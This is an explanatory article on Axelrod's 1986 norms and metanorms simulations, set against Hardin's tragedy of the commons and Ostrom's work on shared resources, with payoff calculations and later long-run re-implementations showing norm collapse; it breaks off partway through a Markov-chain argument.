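# Metanorms in agent-based simulations: punishing non-punishers and the fair use of shared resources

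## Shared pastures, social norms and the cost of punishing

A metanorm is a norm that requires people to punish anyone who sees a violation of another norm and lets it pass. The American political scientist Robert Axelrod built the idea into a computer simulation in 1986 to study how norms can take hold in a group with no central authority to enforce them. Other researchers have since rebuilt his simulation, changed its assumptions and applied the idea to groups that share a limited resource, such as a fishery, an irrigation canal or a pasture.

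### Twenty herders and an extra cow

Suppose 20 herders graze their cattle on one pasture, and each could add one cow. Each extra cow is worth 3 to its owner, but it eats grass that other animals would have eaten, so each of the 19 other herders loses 1. Each extra cow therefore leaves the group 16 worse off.

Adding a cow leaves its owner 3 better off than holding back, however many others add one. If *k* of the other herders add a cow, a herder who holds back ends at −*k*, and one who adds a cow ends at 3 − *k*. Herders who care only about their own returns will therefore all add a cow, and each will end at 3 − 19 = −16. If they had all held back, each would have ended at 0.

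Social scientists call this a social dilemma. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) gives the usual definition: each individual does better by defecting (here, adding the cow) whatever the others do, yet everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The payoffs of 3 and −1 and the group of 20 come from Axelrod's model.

The pasture was already a famous example by then. In *Tragedy of the Commons*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all, where a herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly all of its value, +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in overgrazing, because all the herdsmen share the damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all," Hardin concluded. His real subject was population growth, but most readers remembered the pasture he used to illustrate it.

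Hardin did not think that appeals to conscience would help. People differ in how readily they respond to such appeals, and those who respond become a smaller share of each generation, so the appeals select against conscience itself. He added that the argument works equally well if people are taught their attitudes rather than inheriting them. He recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking fines. He also saw that someone has to apply the coercion, and he quoted the old Latin question of who will watch the watchers, but did not answer it.

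### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying cases that Hardin's argument seemed to rule out. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2009), she objected that Hardin had treated herders like prisoners whom police deliberately keep in separate cells. Unlike them, herders can talk to each other and change the rules they live under.

Her group screened more than 500 case studies for usable records of who the users were, what rules they followed and what condition the resource was in. That left 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. (The lecture gives the number of the 12 government-run systems that performed well as both seven and 40 percent, which cannot both be right.) Among the fishers, 33 of the 44 groups had informal rules about who could fish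 where and how, and 11 had no organisation at all. Fieldworkers chose which cases to write up, and only well-documented ones were kept, so the proportions are a poor guide to how often shared resources survive in general, but the cases are enough to refute the claim that users can never manage on their own.

No particular rule separated the successes from the failures. Ostrom had hoped to find one and gave up. She found regularities at a more general level, which she called design principles, and the lecture lists them in a revised form:

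1. Clear boundaries around both the resource and its legitimate users.
2. Rules that suit local conditions, and costs in proportion to benefits.
3. A say for most users in changing the rules.
4. Monitoring of the users and of the resource, by people who are users or answer to them.
5. Graduated sanctions, which start very low and grow if the same person offends again.
6. Quick, cheap, local ways of settling disputes.
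7. Government recognition of the users' right to make their own rules.
8. Several nested layers of governance, where the resource belongs to a larger system.

Ostrom cites a later review of over 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported these principles. The fourth and fifth principles matter most for metanorms. Every self-organised system in her sample had active monitoring and local punishment of rule-breakers. None used the "grim trigger", a common threat in game theory under which a single violation ends cooperation for good.

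Three decades later, Hardin (1998) conceded in *Extension of The Tragedy of the Commons* that, judging by his critics, his most serious mistake had been to leave out the word "unmanaged". He still held that ruin was inevitable in an unmanaged commons. Ostrom partly agreed, because she found that users who are strangers and cannot communicate effectively do overuse the resource, much as the theory of self-interested players predicts. The dispute is about how often real users are in that position. Frischmann, Marciano and Ramello (2019), in *Tragedy of the Commons after 50 Years*, trace Hardin's error to a confusion between a resource and the way people govern it. A pasture is a resource, while open access and community management are two ways of governing it.

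### A pasture is not a public good

Frischmann and colleagues also complain that economists came to use "tragedy of the commons" as a catchphrase for free riding on public goods. The confusion affects simulations too, since many models that researchers use to discuss shared resources are models of public goods.

Ostrom and her husband Vincent sorted goods by how hard it is to keep people from using them and by whether one person's use leaves less for others, a property called subtractability or rivalry.

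| | One person's use leaves less for others | One person's use leaves others' share intact |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to exclude people | Common-pool resource: fishery, forest, groundwater | Public good: national defence, weather forecast |
| Easy to exclude people | Private good: food, clothing | Toll good: theatre, private club |

People are tempted to free-ride on both goods in the top row because they benefit even if they contribute nothing, but only the common-pool resource can run out. Apesteguia and Maier-Rigaud (2006) argue in *The Role of Rivalry* that this is the fundamental difference between the two dilemmas, and that researchers often treat them alike.

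Ostrom's laboratory experiments give the common-pool case an exact form. Each of eight people received *e* tokens and divided them between a safe market, which paid a fixed return *w* per token, and a second market that worked like a fishery. Someone who put *x*ᵢ tokens into the fishery earned

*u*ᵢ = *w*(*e* − *x*ᵢ) + (*x*ᵢ / Σ*x*) · *F*(Σ*x*),

where Σ*x* is everyone's tokens in the fishery taken together and *F* is the total catch. The second term is a share of the catch in proportion to effort. One person's extra token raises that person's share and shrinks everyone else's. The group did best with 36 tokens in the fishery. Theory predicted 64, at the Nash equilibrium, the point where no player can gain by changing their own choice alone. Players who could not talk put in even more than that. In public-goods experiments the error usually runs the other way: people begin by contributing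 more than the equilibrium amount and drift down towards it. When Ostrom's players could talk face to face, they cut their overuse and earned more, though nothing bound them to their promises.

By this standard, the calculation with 20 herders is closer to a public-goods problem. The twentieth extra cow earns its owner 3, just as the first did, and the grass never runs out. On a real pasture, each added cow would be worth less than the one before, and heavy enough grazing could destroy the pasture's ability to regrow. A model with constant payoffs can still be informative about whether people will enforce a limit, but not about whether that limit is right for the pasture.

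Public goods still belong in any account of the commons, because making and enforcing rules for a common-pool resource amounts to supplying one. Ostrom (1990) observed that a fish caught by one boat is no longer available to the others, but that working rules benefit all users at once, including those who did nothing to set them up.

### Who pays for enforcement?

By Axelrod's definition, a norm exists in a group to the extent that its members usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. Norms are therefore a matter of degree. If 18 of the 20 herders keep to their agreed number of cows and usually confront anyone who does not, they have a stronger norm than if only 12 complied and most ignored violations. Norms can also weaken gradually, which a definition based on written rules would not show.

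In her 1990 book, Ostrom instead defined norms as the values people attach to actions in themselves. Someone who has internalized a norm feels shame and guilt at breaking it. Axelrod's definition captures less, but unlike shame, the violations and punishments it relies on are things a programmer can count.

First-order punishment means punishing a person who broke the rule. A fine or a public rebuke affects only the culprit, which is an advantage over responding by ceasing to cooperate oneself. A herder who responds to a neighbour's extra cow by adding another hurts the culprit by 1, but also hurts each of 18 people who did nothing wrong by the same amount, and they may mistake the response for a new offence.

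Punishment also burdens the punisher, who gives up time, risks a quarrel and may lose a friend. Modellers combine these losses into a single number, the enforcement cost. Suppose that confronting the owner of an extra cow has an enforcement cost of 2 and prevents one further cow, which spares each of the 19 other herders, including the punisher, a loss of 1. Together, the 19 have a net gain of 17. The punisher, however, bears the whole enforcement cost and ends up 1 worse off, while the other 18 each gain 1 without punishing anyone.

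Those 18 keep to their own limits and may sincerely want the norm to survive, but they are second-order free riders, people who obey the rule and leave enforcing it to others. The social theorist Jon Elster, whom Ostrom quotes, made the same point about trade unions. Workers might all be better off if everyone shunned those who refuse to join, but each does better still by leaving the shunning to colleagues. Elster wrote that punishment is itself a public good. An extra incentive to punish would not solve the problem, because somebody would have to supply that incentive, and the free riding would begin again at a third level.

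Ostrom thought that this reasoning, followed strictly, left little reason to make rules at all. Without monitoring, nobody can credibly promise to keep the rules, and without credible promises there is little point in proposing any. An outside enforcer solves the problem only if the theorist can explain why the enforcer would do the work. In theories of the firm and the state, the owner or ruler enforces the rules because he keeps the surplus that good order produces. A group of twenty equal herders has no such person. Yet some groups of users do monitor and punish each other at their own expense, and Ostrom wrote in 1990 that theory had no coherent explanation of why some succeed and others fail.

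One possible solution is a metanorm, under which herders who ignore an extra cow can expect to be punished themselves. If the expected penalty is worse than a confrontation with the cow's owner, they do better to confront the owner. Elster's objection still applies, because punishing bystanders is also a burden on whoever does it. It is hard to settle by argument alone whether the metanorm would hold or herders would avoid punishing bystanders too, so Axelrod turned to simulation.

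### Simulating the herders

The traditional tool for such problems is game theory with fully rational players. In her lecture, Ostrom describes these players as knowing every available strategy and the outcome each will lead to, given the likely behaviour of others, and choosing whatever serves them best. The assumption of full rationality has worked well for competitive markets but much less well for social dilemmas, where it predicts less cooperation than fieldworkers find. Ostrom thought it more reasonable to assume that people who depend on a complicated resource learn by trial and error.

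An agent-based simulation can represent that kind of learning. The modeller writes a program containing many decision-makers, called agents, gives each a few simple rules, and watches what the group does as they interact. Ghorbani and Bravo (2016), in *Managing the commons*, explain why this is useful for research on shared resources. In the field, too many factors change at once, and institutions may take longer to develop than most research projects last. In the laboratory, it is difficult to keep large groups of people interacting over long periods, whereas a simulation can run large groups of agents for as long as needed.

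Strategies in these models usually change through an evolutionary update, in which successful ones spread, rather than through agents reasoning about what is best. In a typical version described by Galan and Izquierdo, the program adds up each agent's earnings over several rounds and then replaces the whole population. An agent whose total is at least one standard deviation above the average leaves two copies of its strategy, an agent at least one standard deviation below leaves none, and the rest leave one each. Small random changes during copying, called mutations, allow strategies that nobody currently uses to appear. The update can represent birth and death, but it can equally represent people imitating neighbours who seem to be doing well. Ghorbani and Bravo model imitation directly. When their agents' earnings fall too low, the agents either copy their most successful neighbour or try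 something new.

This kind of update puts enforcers at a disadvantage because an agent's success depends on how its payoff compares with the others'. Suppose the confrontation on the pasture had prevented three extra cows instead of one. The punisher would have given up 2 to save 3, which a rational herder might well think worthwhile. But the 18 bystanders would each have saved 3 and given up nothing, so the punisher would still trail each of them by 2, and the next generation would tend to copy the bystanders. Hardin's argument about conscience has the same structure, but it concerns self-restraint rather than willingness to punish.

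Galan and Izquierdo warn that agent-based models are often too complicated to analyze mathematically, and that even the people who build them may not know whether a surprising result comes from the assumption under study or from an arbitrary choice in the program. Ostrom valued such models but doubted that anyone could build one for the more complex field settings.

Axelrod's simulations and later ones bear on two questions. The first is whether metanorms, under which bystanders are punished for failing to punish, can sustain restraint, or whether the population returns to ruin as the costs of punishing add up. The second is whether the norm that survives divides the resource and the work of protecting it fairly. Axelrod's definition of a norm doesn't require fairness: it covers herders who punish anyone for grazing more than an equal share, but also herders who punish anyone for objecting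 when one family grazes double. Hardin was prepared to accept an unfair arrangement if the alternative was losing the pasture, writing that "Injustice is preferable to total ruin." Ostrom's second design principle, that costs should be in proportion to benefits, suggests that an unfair arrangement may not be safe in the long run either.

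## Axelrod's norms game (1986): why punishment alone fails

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, Axelrod (1986) tested ordinary punishment alone before turning to metanorms. In his norms game, players can break a rule for their own gain, and anyone who sees them do it can give up some of their own payoff to punish them. Players who ignore a violation they see face no penalty.

Axelrod's norms game grew out of his earlier work on the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can deter the other from defecting by defecting in return. This fails in larger groups, which *The Complexity of Cooperation* (1997) attributes to players having no way to direct their response at the defector. Overgrazing of common land was one of the problems Axelrod had in mind. He therefore gave players a punishment that affects only the defector. To keep the problem from becoming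 trivial, he also made detection uncertain and had each act of punishment lower the punisher's own score.

### The rules

Each of 20 players gets opportunities to defect. Each opportunity has a number *S*, the chance that any given other player will see the defection. The program draws *S* uniformly between 0 and 1 for each opportunity, and the player knows its value before deciding. Axelrod's example of a defection is cheating on an exam. On the pasture, *S* would be high for a cow added in full view of the village and low for one added behind a hill. Each of the 19 other players has a separate chance to notice, so defections rarely go unseen. Even when *S* is 0.1, at least one player sees the defection 86 percent of the time.

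A player's strategy consists of two traits, boldness (*B*) and vengefulness (*V*). The player defects whenever *S* is lower than *B*. Vengefulness is the probability that the player punishes a defection it has seen. Each trait takes one of eight values (0/7, 1/7, ..., 7/7), so there are 64 possible strategies.

| Event | Who it affects | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation (*T*) | The defector | +3 |
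| Hurt (*H*) | Each of the 19 other players | −1 |
| Punishment (*P*) | The defector, once for each punisher | −9 |
| Enforcement cost (*E*) | The punisher, for each act of punishment | −2 |

If a player passes up the opportunity, nobody's score changes.

Sobkowicz (2003), in *Analysis of Norms Game in networked societies*, pointed out that anyone can punish anyone and that the punishments add up, so they easily outweigh the benefit of defecting. If all 19 others punish the same defection, the defector loses 171 points for a gain of 3. Weak penalties therefore would not explain a failure of the norm in this game.

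After every player has had four opportunities, the program adds up the scores and produces a new generation by the copying rule described earlier, based on how far each score lies from the average. Axelrod thought imitation was the most natural interpretation of this step for norms.

The program stores each trait as three binary digits, and each digit has a 1 percent chance of flipping when copied. With six digits per player and 20 players, that comes to a little over one mutation per generation. In ordinary binary notation the leading digit is worth 4/7, so one flip can turn a player who never defects into one who defects at more than half of its opportunities.

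Axelrod's copying rule can produce more or fewer than 20 players, and he did not say how he brought the number back to 20. His original program might have shown how, but the online archive for his book listed no materials for this chapter (University of Michigan Center for the Study of Complex Systems, *Chapter 3. Promoting Norms*, 1996). Galan and Izquierdo added or removed players at random to restore the number.

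### What happened to Lee

To show how the scoring works, Axelrod followed a first-generation player he called Lee, who had a boldness of 2/7 and a vengefulness of 4/7.

Only one of Lee's four opportunities had an *S* below 2/7, so Lee defected once and gained 3 points. One other player saw it and punished Lee, who lost 9. The other 19 players had 76 opportunities between them and defected 36 times, which cost Lee 36 points. Lee saw about half of those defections and punished nine of them, at a cost of 18. The total was

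3 − 9 − 36 − 18 = −60.

The 36 points matter less than their size suggests, because reproduction depends on how a player's score compares with the others', and everyone in the group suffered from roughly the same number of defections. Lee stood apart by losing 6 points from defecting and 18 from punishing. Enforcing the norm was therefore Lee's largest avoidable loss. Lee would have finished at −42 without punishing and at −54 without defecting.

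Those 18 points took 81 points from defectors, which made bold strategies less likely to spread. But players keep the same strategy for a whole generation, so a punished defector is just as ready to defect at the next opportunity. The benefit comes only in later generations, when there may be fewer bold players, and it goes to everyone, including the successors of those who never punished anybody.

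### The incentives in formulas

Lee's score depended on a few random draws, but the average incentives are easy to work out. Let *b* and *v* be one player's boldness and vengefulness, and let *B* and *V* be those of the other players, whom we treat as identical for simplicity.

A player with boldness *b* defects whenever *S* falls below *b*, which happens with probability *b*. Across those occasions *S* averages *b*/2. The probability that the player defects and that a given other player sees it is therefore

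*b* × *b*/2 = *b*²/2.

Each of the 19 others who sees the defection punishes it with probability *V*, at a cost to the defector of 9 points. The expected loss from punishment is 19 × 9 × *V* × *b*²/2, or 85.5*Vb*², and the player's own defections earn, per opportunity,

3*b* − 85.5*Vb*².

The gain from defecting rises in proportion to boldness, while the loss from punishment rises with the square of boldness, because a bolder player defects more often and at riskier moments. If *V* is 0.5, about the average in a random starting population, a fully bold player has a net loss of nearly 40 points per opportunity, or 159 over a generation.

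As vengefulness declines, defecting starts to raise a player's score, and cautious defection does so first. A boldness of 1/7 scores better than none once *V* drops below about 0.25. For full boldness the threshold is about 0.035, which is lower than the average vengefulness if one of the 19 other players were fully vengeful and the rest not at all. The threshold is slightly higher when scores are compared with the group average, because each defection also takes a point from every other player. A single fully bold player in an otherwise restrained group then scores above average once *V* is below about 0.047.

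The calculation for punishing is simpler. In each round, a player can expect to see 19 × *B*²/2 defections, punishes a fraction *v* of them and pays 2 points each time. The cost is

19*vB*²

per round, and there is no gain to set against it. A player who punishes less always keeps more points, unless nobody defects at all, in which case vengefulness makes no difference.

Because reproduction depends on relative scores, a player might still benefit from giving up 2 points to take 9 from a rival. Galan and Izquierdo describe a group with two fully bold players, where nobody else defects and nobody punishes. If one of the two starts punishing the other, it becomes the sole top scorer. This works only when there are few players to punish. In a group of 20 equally bold players, a player who switches from never punishing to always punishing loses 19*B*² per round, while each of the others loses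 only 4.5*B*². With these payoffs, punishing everyone would give the punisher an edge only in a group of five or fewer, and even then not over a player who neither defected nor punished.

### Five runs and three kinds of ending

Axelrod ran the simulation five times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with high vengefulness and very low boldness, so a norm against defection had at least partly taken hold. Two ended with both traits low. In the other two, the norm collapsed, leaving high boldness and almost no vengefulness.

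Five runs with three different endings are weak evidence for any general conclusion, and Galan and Izquierdo describe them as "not conclusive at all". But the runs also contained 500 populations, one for each generation of each run, and Axelrod used the changes from one generation to the next to infer how the game tends to develop. He found a path with three stages, which suggests that the runs with different endings had reached different points on the same path.

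Boldness falls sharply at first, before vengefulness does, because it lowers players' scores more. In a random starting population, the formulas give a loss of about 159 points over a generation for full boldness and about 27 for full vengefulness. The boldest players therefore leave few copies.

Vengefulness then gradually declines. Once the others' boldness is down to 1/7, even a player who punishes every defection it sees loses less than 2 points per generation by punishing. Chance differences in who defects and who sees it can easily outweigh this loss, but it always works against the punishers, and they have no compensating advantage.

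When few punishers remain, boldness returns, sometimes quickly. If no vengefulness is left, a fully bold player finishes each round 4 points ahead of every restrained player. Under the copying rule, fully bold players roughly double in number until they make up half the group. The restrained players then fall a standard deviation below the average and leave no copies. Starting from one mutant, fully bold players take over in about six generations, barring bad luck when the group is randomly trimmed back to 20 players.

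Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2010) later re-implemented the game in *An Analysis of Norm Emergence in Axelrod's Model* and found much the same thing. They ran it ten times, for 100 generations each. One run ended with high vengefulness and low boldness, two ended in collapse, and seven ended with both traits low. In one of the collapses, both traits had been falling until around the 60th generation, when average boldness jumped to 1. They traced the jump to a mutation that sharply raised one player's boldness when the group had nearly stopped punishing.

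They also looked at how a run can end with the norm in place. In their example, every remaining player was highly vengeful by the time the bold players had died out. Restrained players who leave punishment to others could have outcompeted the punishers, but there happened to be none, so the norm survived. Mutation can bring these free riders back at any time.

To test the role of mutation, Mahmoud and colleagues switched it off and ran the game 40 times for a million generations each. None of the runs collapsed. This fits the explanation, but it gives little reason to expect a norm to last in practice. According to the online appendix *Axelrod's metanorms models*, a population without mutation can never change once all its members follow the same strategy. A group that has lost all its punishers is then safe only because no bold player can ever appear in it. A group sharing a real pasture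 lacks this protection, because people try new things and newcomers arrive.

Norm collapse is much harder to leave than the other two outcomes. When everyone is fully bold and nobody punishes, each player scores −16 per round. If one player starts punishing every defection it sees, it punishes between nine and ten players per round on average and scores −35, while the others score −20.5. A player who only stops defecting scores −19, while the others score −15. Collapse is therefore an evolutionarily stable state, meaning that any single player who changes strategy does worse than the rest. Galan and Izquierdo proved that it is the only such state in the norms game with Axelrod's payoffs if the traits can vary continuously. Their much longer simulations confirmed that the norm almost always collapses in the end.

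### The pasture between fines and ruin

On a shared pasture, the game begins with herders who differ widely in how readily they add cows and how readily they confront others. So many neighbours soon fine those who add cows freely that the others don't copy them. For a while, herders show restraint and the grass stays in reasonable condition. Those who still patrol find few violations, but each confrontation leaves them worse off than neighbours who confront no one, so patrolling declines. Eventually someone adds a cow without being punished, and the others follow.

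During the spell of restraint, it would be hard to tell from the number of cows whether the norm was healthy. When boldness is low, the pasture looks similar whether vengefulness is high or low, but a new offender would meet much resistance only if vengefulness is high. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore describe the state with both traits low as "tending to norm collapse", even though its members are behaving well. Axelrod's definition of a norm distinguishes the two cases because it requires punishment as well as compliance.

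The game also gives an early answer on fairness, at least as regards the work of enforcement. Take a group in which one herder always adds a cow, one punishes every violation she sees, and the other 18 do neither. These are their average scores each time the defector has an opportunity:

| Herder | Calculation | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | 3 − 9/2 | −1.5 |
| Each of the 18 bystanders | −1 | −1 |
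| Punisher | −1 − 2/2 | −2 |

The punisher helps the group. Without her, the defector would have scored +3, and others would have had good reason to copy him. Because she punishes him, he scores lower than the bystanders, but she scores lower still. If the scores over a generation match these averages, both fall more than one standard deviation below the group's average and leave no copies. The next generation then consists entirely of the bystanders' successors, who will not add a cow themselves and will not stop another herder who does.

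## Axelrod's metanorms game (1986): punishing those who do not punish

In the norms game, players who ignored a violation always kept more points than players who punished it. Axelrod later wrote that this result showed him he needed another mechanism for norms to emerge and last, which he named "metanorms". He kept the 20 players, the payoffs and the copying rule of the norms game, and let players punish each other for ignoring a violation.

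### The added step

Suppose player *i* defects, and player *j* sees it but does not punish *i*. Each of the 18 remaining players has a chance to notice that *j* did nothing. A player *k* who notices may punish *j*, in which case *j* loses 9 points (*P*′ = −9) and *k* loses 2 (*E*′ = −2), the same amounts as for punishing a defector. The chance of noticing is again *S*, the number drawn for *i*'s opportunity to defect, so a failure to punish is as hard to see as the defection itself.

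The chain stops at that point, because nobody can punish *k* for ignoring *j*.

Three of the 20 herders are Ida, Jonas and Karin. Ida can add a cow, and Jonas will see it if she does. Karin will miss the cow but may notice that Jonas saw it and kept quiet. The other 17 notice nothing, and each loses 1 if Ida adds the cow.

| What happens | Ida | Jonas | Karin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ida holds back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
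| Ida adds a cow and Jonas punishes her | 3 − 9 = −6 | −1 − 2 = −3 | −1 |
| Ida adds a cow, Jonas looks away, Karin does nothing | +3 | −1 | −1 |
| Ida adds a cow, Jonas looks away, Karin punishes him | +3 | −1 − 9 = −10 | −1 − 2 = −3 |

In the norms game, Jonas saves 2 points by not punishing and risks nothing. In the metanorms game, he also risks losing 9 points if Karin punishes him, so not punishing is worthwhile only if the chance of that is below 2/9, or about 22 percent. In the full game, 18 players could punish him. If their average vengefulness is *V*, his expected loss from not punishing is 18 × 9 × *SV*, or 162*SV*. For a cow with an even chance of being seen, this exceeds 2 points once *V* is above about 0.025.

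When Karin punishes Jonas for not confronting Ida, Ida still keeps the 3 points she gained by breaking the rule. Metapunishment therefore protects the pasture only indirectly, by making players who confront her more successful than players who don't.

### One number for both kinds of punishment

Karin's motive is harder to explain. She gives up 2 points, gets nothing back, and would have faced no penalty for doing nothing, so Elster's objection also applies to punishing non-punishers.

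Axelrod's model assumes that a single trait, vengefulness, sets both the probability that a player punishes a defection and the probability that they punish someone who ignored one. If a player's successors become less willing to punish those who ignore defections, they also become less willing to punish defectors, and other players will then punish them for it. Axelrod recognised that the system of punishment could break down without this link, and later modellers tested whether it would.

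### Five runs with the same ending

Axelrod ran the metanorms game five times for 100 generations each, as he had the norms game. The norm became established in all five runs, with very little boldness and a great deal of vengefulness. Even the most successful run of the norms game had established the norm only partly.

Axelrod argued that players become vengeful to protect themselves, because anyone who lets a defection pass risks punishment. Vengeful strategies therefore spread, and once most players are vengeful, players gain nothing from being bold.

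The formulas from the norms game need two more terms to show how strong this incentive is. A player suffers metapunishment only if the player sees a defection and somebody else then sees the player ignore it. Each sighting has probability *S*, and when a player with boldness *B* defects, *S*² averages *B*²/3. There are 19 possible defectors and 18 possible watchers for each. Per round, a player with vengefulness *v* can therefore expect to lose

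19 × 18 × 9 × *V*(1 − *v*) × *B*³/3 = 1,026*V*(1 − *v*)*B*³

for looking away, and to pay

19 × 18 × 2 × (1 − *V*)*v* × *B*³/3 = 228(1 − *V*)*vB*³

for punishing others who look away. The cost of punishing defectors is still 19*vB*².

In a random starting population, a player who never punishes loses about 586 points over a generation from being punished for not punishing. A player who always punishes loses about 157, with 27 from punishing defectors and 130 from punishing bystanders. This 429-point difference is much larger than the loss of about 159 that a fully bold player takes by defecting, so the most lenient players are at an even greater disadvantage than the boldest. Defecting then becomes steadily less attractive as vengefulness (*V*) rises. When *V* reaches 0.9, a fully bold player loses about 74 points per opportunity to defect, and even a player with a boldness of 1/7 loses about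 one.

The outcome also depends heavily on using one number for both kinds of punishment. A player who punished every defector and no bystanders would lose only 27 points and easily outscore both others, but Axelrod's rules do not allow that strategy.

Players can lose so many points for ignoring defections because they have so many chances to ignore them. A player has one opportunity to defect per round but may witness 19 defections. Galan and Izquierdo calculated that a player could suffer up to 342 metapunishments in a single round, for a loss of 3,078 points.

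The first generations therefore lose many points while establishing the norm. In a random first generation, the average player would receive about seven punishments for defecting and 33 for looking away, and would finish with about −465 points. If the norm collapsed completely, each player would score −64 over the same four rounds. The losses from punishment disappear as defections become rare, so later generations score far better than they would in a collapse.

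### Starting with too few punishers

Axelrod concluded that metanorms can prevent defections "if the initial conditions are favorable enough". If vengefulness starts too low, players risk little by ignoring a defection, so they have little reason to become vengeful, and the norm collapses as before.

The group of herders in which one always adds a cow shows where the tipping point lies. Suppose some of the other 19 punish every violation and every bystander they notice, while the rest do neither. These are the average scores each time the defector has an opportunity:

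| Number of punishers | Defector | Each bystander | Each punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | −4 | −14 |
| 3 | −10.5 | −10 | −12.7 |
| 4 | −15 | −13 | −12 |
| 10 | −42 | −31 | −8 |

A lone punisher scores much lower than the −2 she scored without metanorms, because she now punishes the 18 bystanders as well as the defector. The defector has the best score in the group. Punishing is still the worst strategy with three punishers, but it becomes the best with four. Each further punisher increases its advantage, because there are more people to punish the bystanders and fewer bystanders to punish.

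Four fully vengeful players in a group of 20 give an average vengefulness of 0.2. According to the formulas, the threshold for a random starting population is also about 0.2. Axelrod's populations started at about 0.5 on average, and fewer than one random group in 10,000 would start as low as 0.2. His five runs were therefore almost certain to start on the favourable side of this threshold, so they are little evidence of what would happen in a village where hardly anyone is used to confronting a neighbour.

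The article won the prize for best paper at the American Political Science Association's 1985 meeting, and other works had cited it 317 times by 2006. In the abstract, Axelrod cautiously described metanorms as "one interesting possibility". Galan and Izquierdo later gave reason for that caution when they ran the simulation for much longer and found that, with Axelrod's own settings, the norm usually collapses in the end.

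### Metanorms in history

Axelrod took his first example from a lynching in Texas in 1930. A mob burned down a courthouse to kill a black prisoner accused of attacking a white woman. When a man in the crowd remarked that the fire was a shame, someone hit him in the mouth with a bottle. Axelrod did not name the town, but the details match the Texas Historical Commission's marker in Sherman, *Sherman Riot of 1930* (2021). The prisoner there, a farm labourer named George Hughes, suffocated in the courthouse vault while the mob kept firefighters from the flames. A court convicted one person of arson and inciting a riot, but the authorities charged nobody with lynching or murder.

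Axelrod's second example was denunciation in communist states. When the authorities accused someone, they expected others to join in and treated refusal as an offence against the group. This is closer to the game than the Texas case, where the man with the broken teeth had voiced disapproval rather than merely failed to take part. But the authorities began the process, and Axelrod's game has no authorities.

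The third example involved governments and companies. After Poland declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan banned American sales of oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union, which was building a pipeline to supply Western Europe. European manufacturers kept supplying equipment for the pipeline. On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms producing under American licences (Reagan Library, 1982). French, British, Italian and German companies defied him (Hardt and Gold, *Soviet Gas Pipeline*, October 1982), and the United States responded by cutting them off from American oil and gas equipment. In the game's terms, the Soviet Union was Ida, the Europeans were Jonas, and the United States was Karin.

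The comparison is limited because Jonas suffers from Ida's cow and would like someone else to deal with it, whereas the European governments wanted the pipeline, which promised orders for struggling industries and an alternative to OPEC oil. They disputed that there was anything to punish. Metapunishment was also costly for the United States, and the leaders of the US Chamber of Commerce objected that controls on foreign firms would damage the country's reputation as a reliable supplier. Reagan lifted the sanctions on November 13, less than five months after extending them, and said in a radio address that the allies had agreed on stronger measures (Reagan Library, 1982). This is a weak example of a metanorm at work because one country tried to impose it on others that did not accept the underlying norm, and the companies did not give in.

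The other two examples are more troubling because in them pressure on bystanders helped uphold cruel rules. Nothing in the game prevents this. Jonas decides whether to confront Ida by weighing a certain loss of 2 points against a possible loss of 9, without considering the harm her cow does to the herd. He would have the same reason to punish her for sharing her hay with an outcast family.

Axelrod was optimistic about where norms were heading, writing in 1997 that the spread of global norms had generally been progressive and citing the virtual elimination of colonialism, duelling and slavery. This is a judgement about history that his simulation does not support. He also simulated a version of the game with two unequal groups, which is more directly relevant to fairness.

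### Other ways to support a norm

Metanorms were one of eight mechanisms Axelrod proposed, and he discussed most of the others without simulating them. Dominance means that one group is strong enough to impose a norm on another. Internalization means people feel bad about breaking the norm, so the temptation payoff *T* shrinks or even turns negative. It can also make people enjoy enforcing a norm, which would turn the enforcement cost into a gain. Deterrence requires players who look ahead, which his simulated players cannot do, and who accept the cost of punishing one violation to prevent later ones. Social proof is the tendency to take what others do as a guide to what is right. Voluntary membership in a group makes people more reluctant to break its rules and clarifies what counts as a violation. Law adds the power of the state and paid enforcers such as police and judges. Reputation matters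 because others learn from a violation what kind of person they are dealing with.

Several of these could stop people from free riding on enforcement without punishing bystanders. If the herders hire a warden, for instance, no neighbour has to lose 2 points by confronting Ida, though the herders must still agree to pay the warden's wages. Reputation can persuade people to follow a norm at great risk to themselves. Axelrod's article opens with the American statesman Alexander Hamilton, who wrote down five reasons for refusing to fight a duel with Aaron Burr in 1804. Hamilton fought anyway because he believed that he could not remain useful in public life if he defied public opinion on duelling, and Burr killed him.

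## The 2005 re-implementation: metanorms over a million generations

Axelrod's five runs of the metanorms game all ended with the norm in place, but he stopped them after 100 generations. Galan and Izquierdo rebuilt both of his games from the published description and ran each one 1,000 times, for up to a million generations. This gave players about 80 billion opportunities to defect in each game, compared with 40,000 in Axelrod's five runs. Galan and Izquierdo did not criticize Axelrod for the smaller scale of his runs, because nobody had that much computing power in 1986.

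In the norms game, outcomes were still mixed after 100 generations, but the norm almost always collapsed in the end, as Axelrod had expected.

The metanorms game also matched Axelrod's description at generation 100, with the norm in place in almost every run. But as the runs continued, the norm collapsed in more and more of them, and eventually in most. Mahmoud and colleagues, who checked the result in 2010, put the final share of collapsed runs at nearly 70 percent, reached after about 300,000 generations.

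### Why the starting population stops mattering

Galan and Izquierdo showed that initial conditions cannot affect the long-run outcome, whatever the payoffs, whereas Axelrod had concluded that metanorms work if the initial conditions are favourable enough.

They base their argument on treating the simulation as a Markov chain, a process that moves between a fixed set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here, a state is a list of the 20 players' strategies. Scores return to zero at the start of each generation, so nothing else carries over. Each player can have any of 64 strategies, so there are 64²⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁶.

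Mutation can flip any combination of the players' binary digits, so the population can jump from any state to any other in one generation, though the chance can be as small as 10⁻²⁴⁰, when all 120 digits must flip. In a finite Markov chain with this property, the probability of finding the population in a given state approaches a fixed value that does not depend on the starting population.

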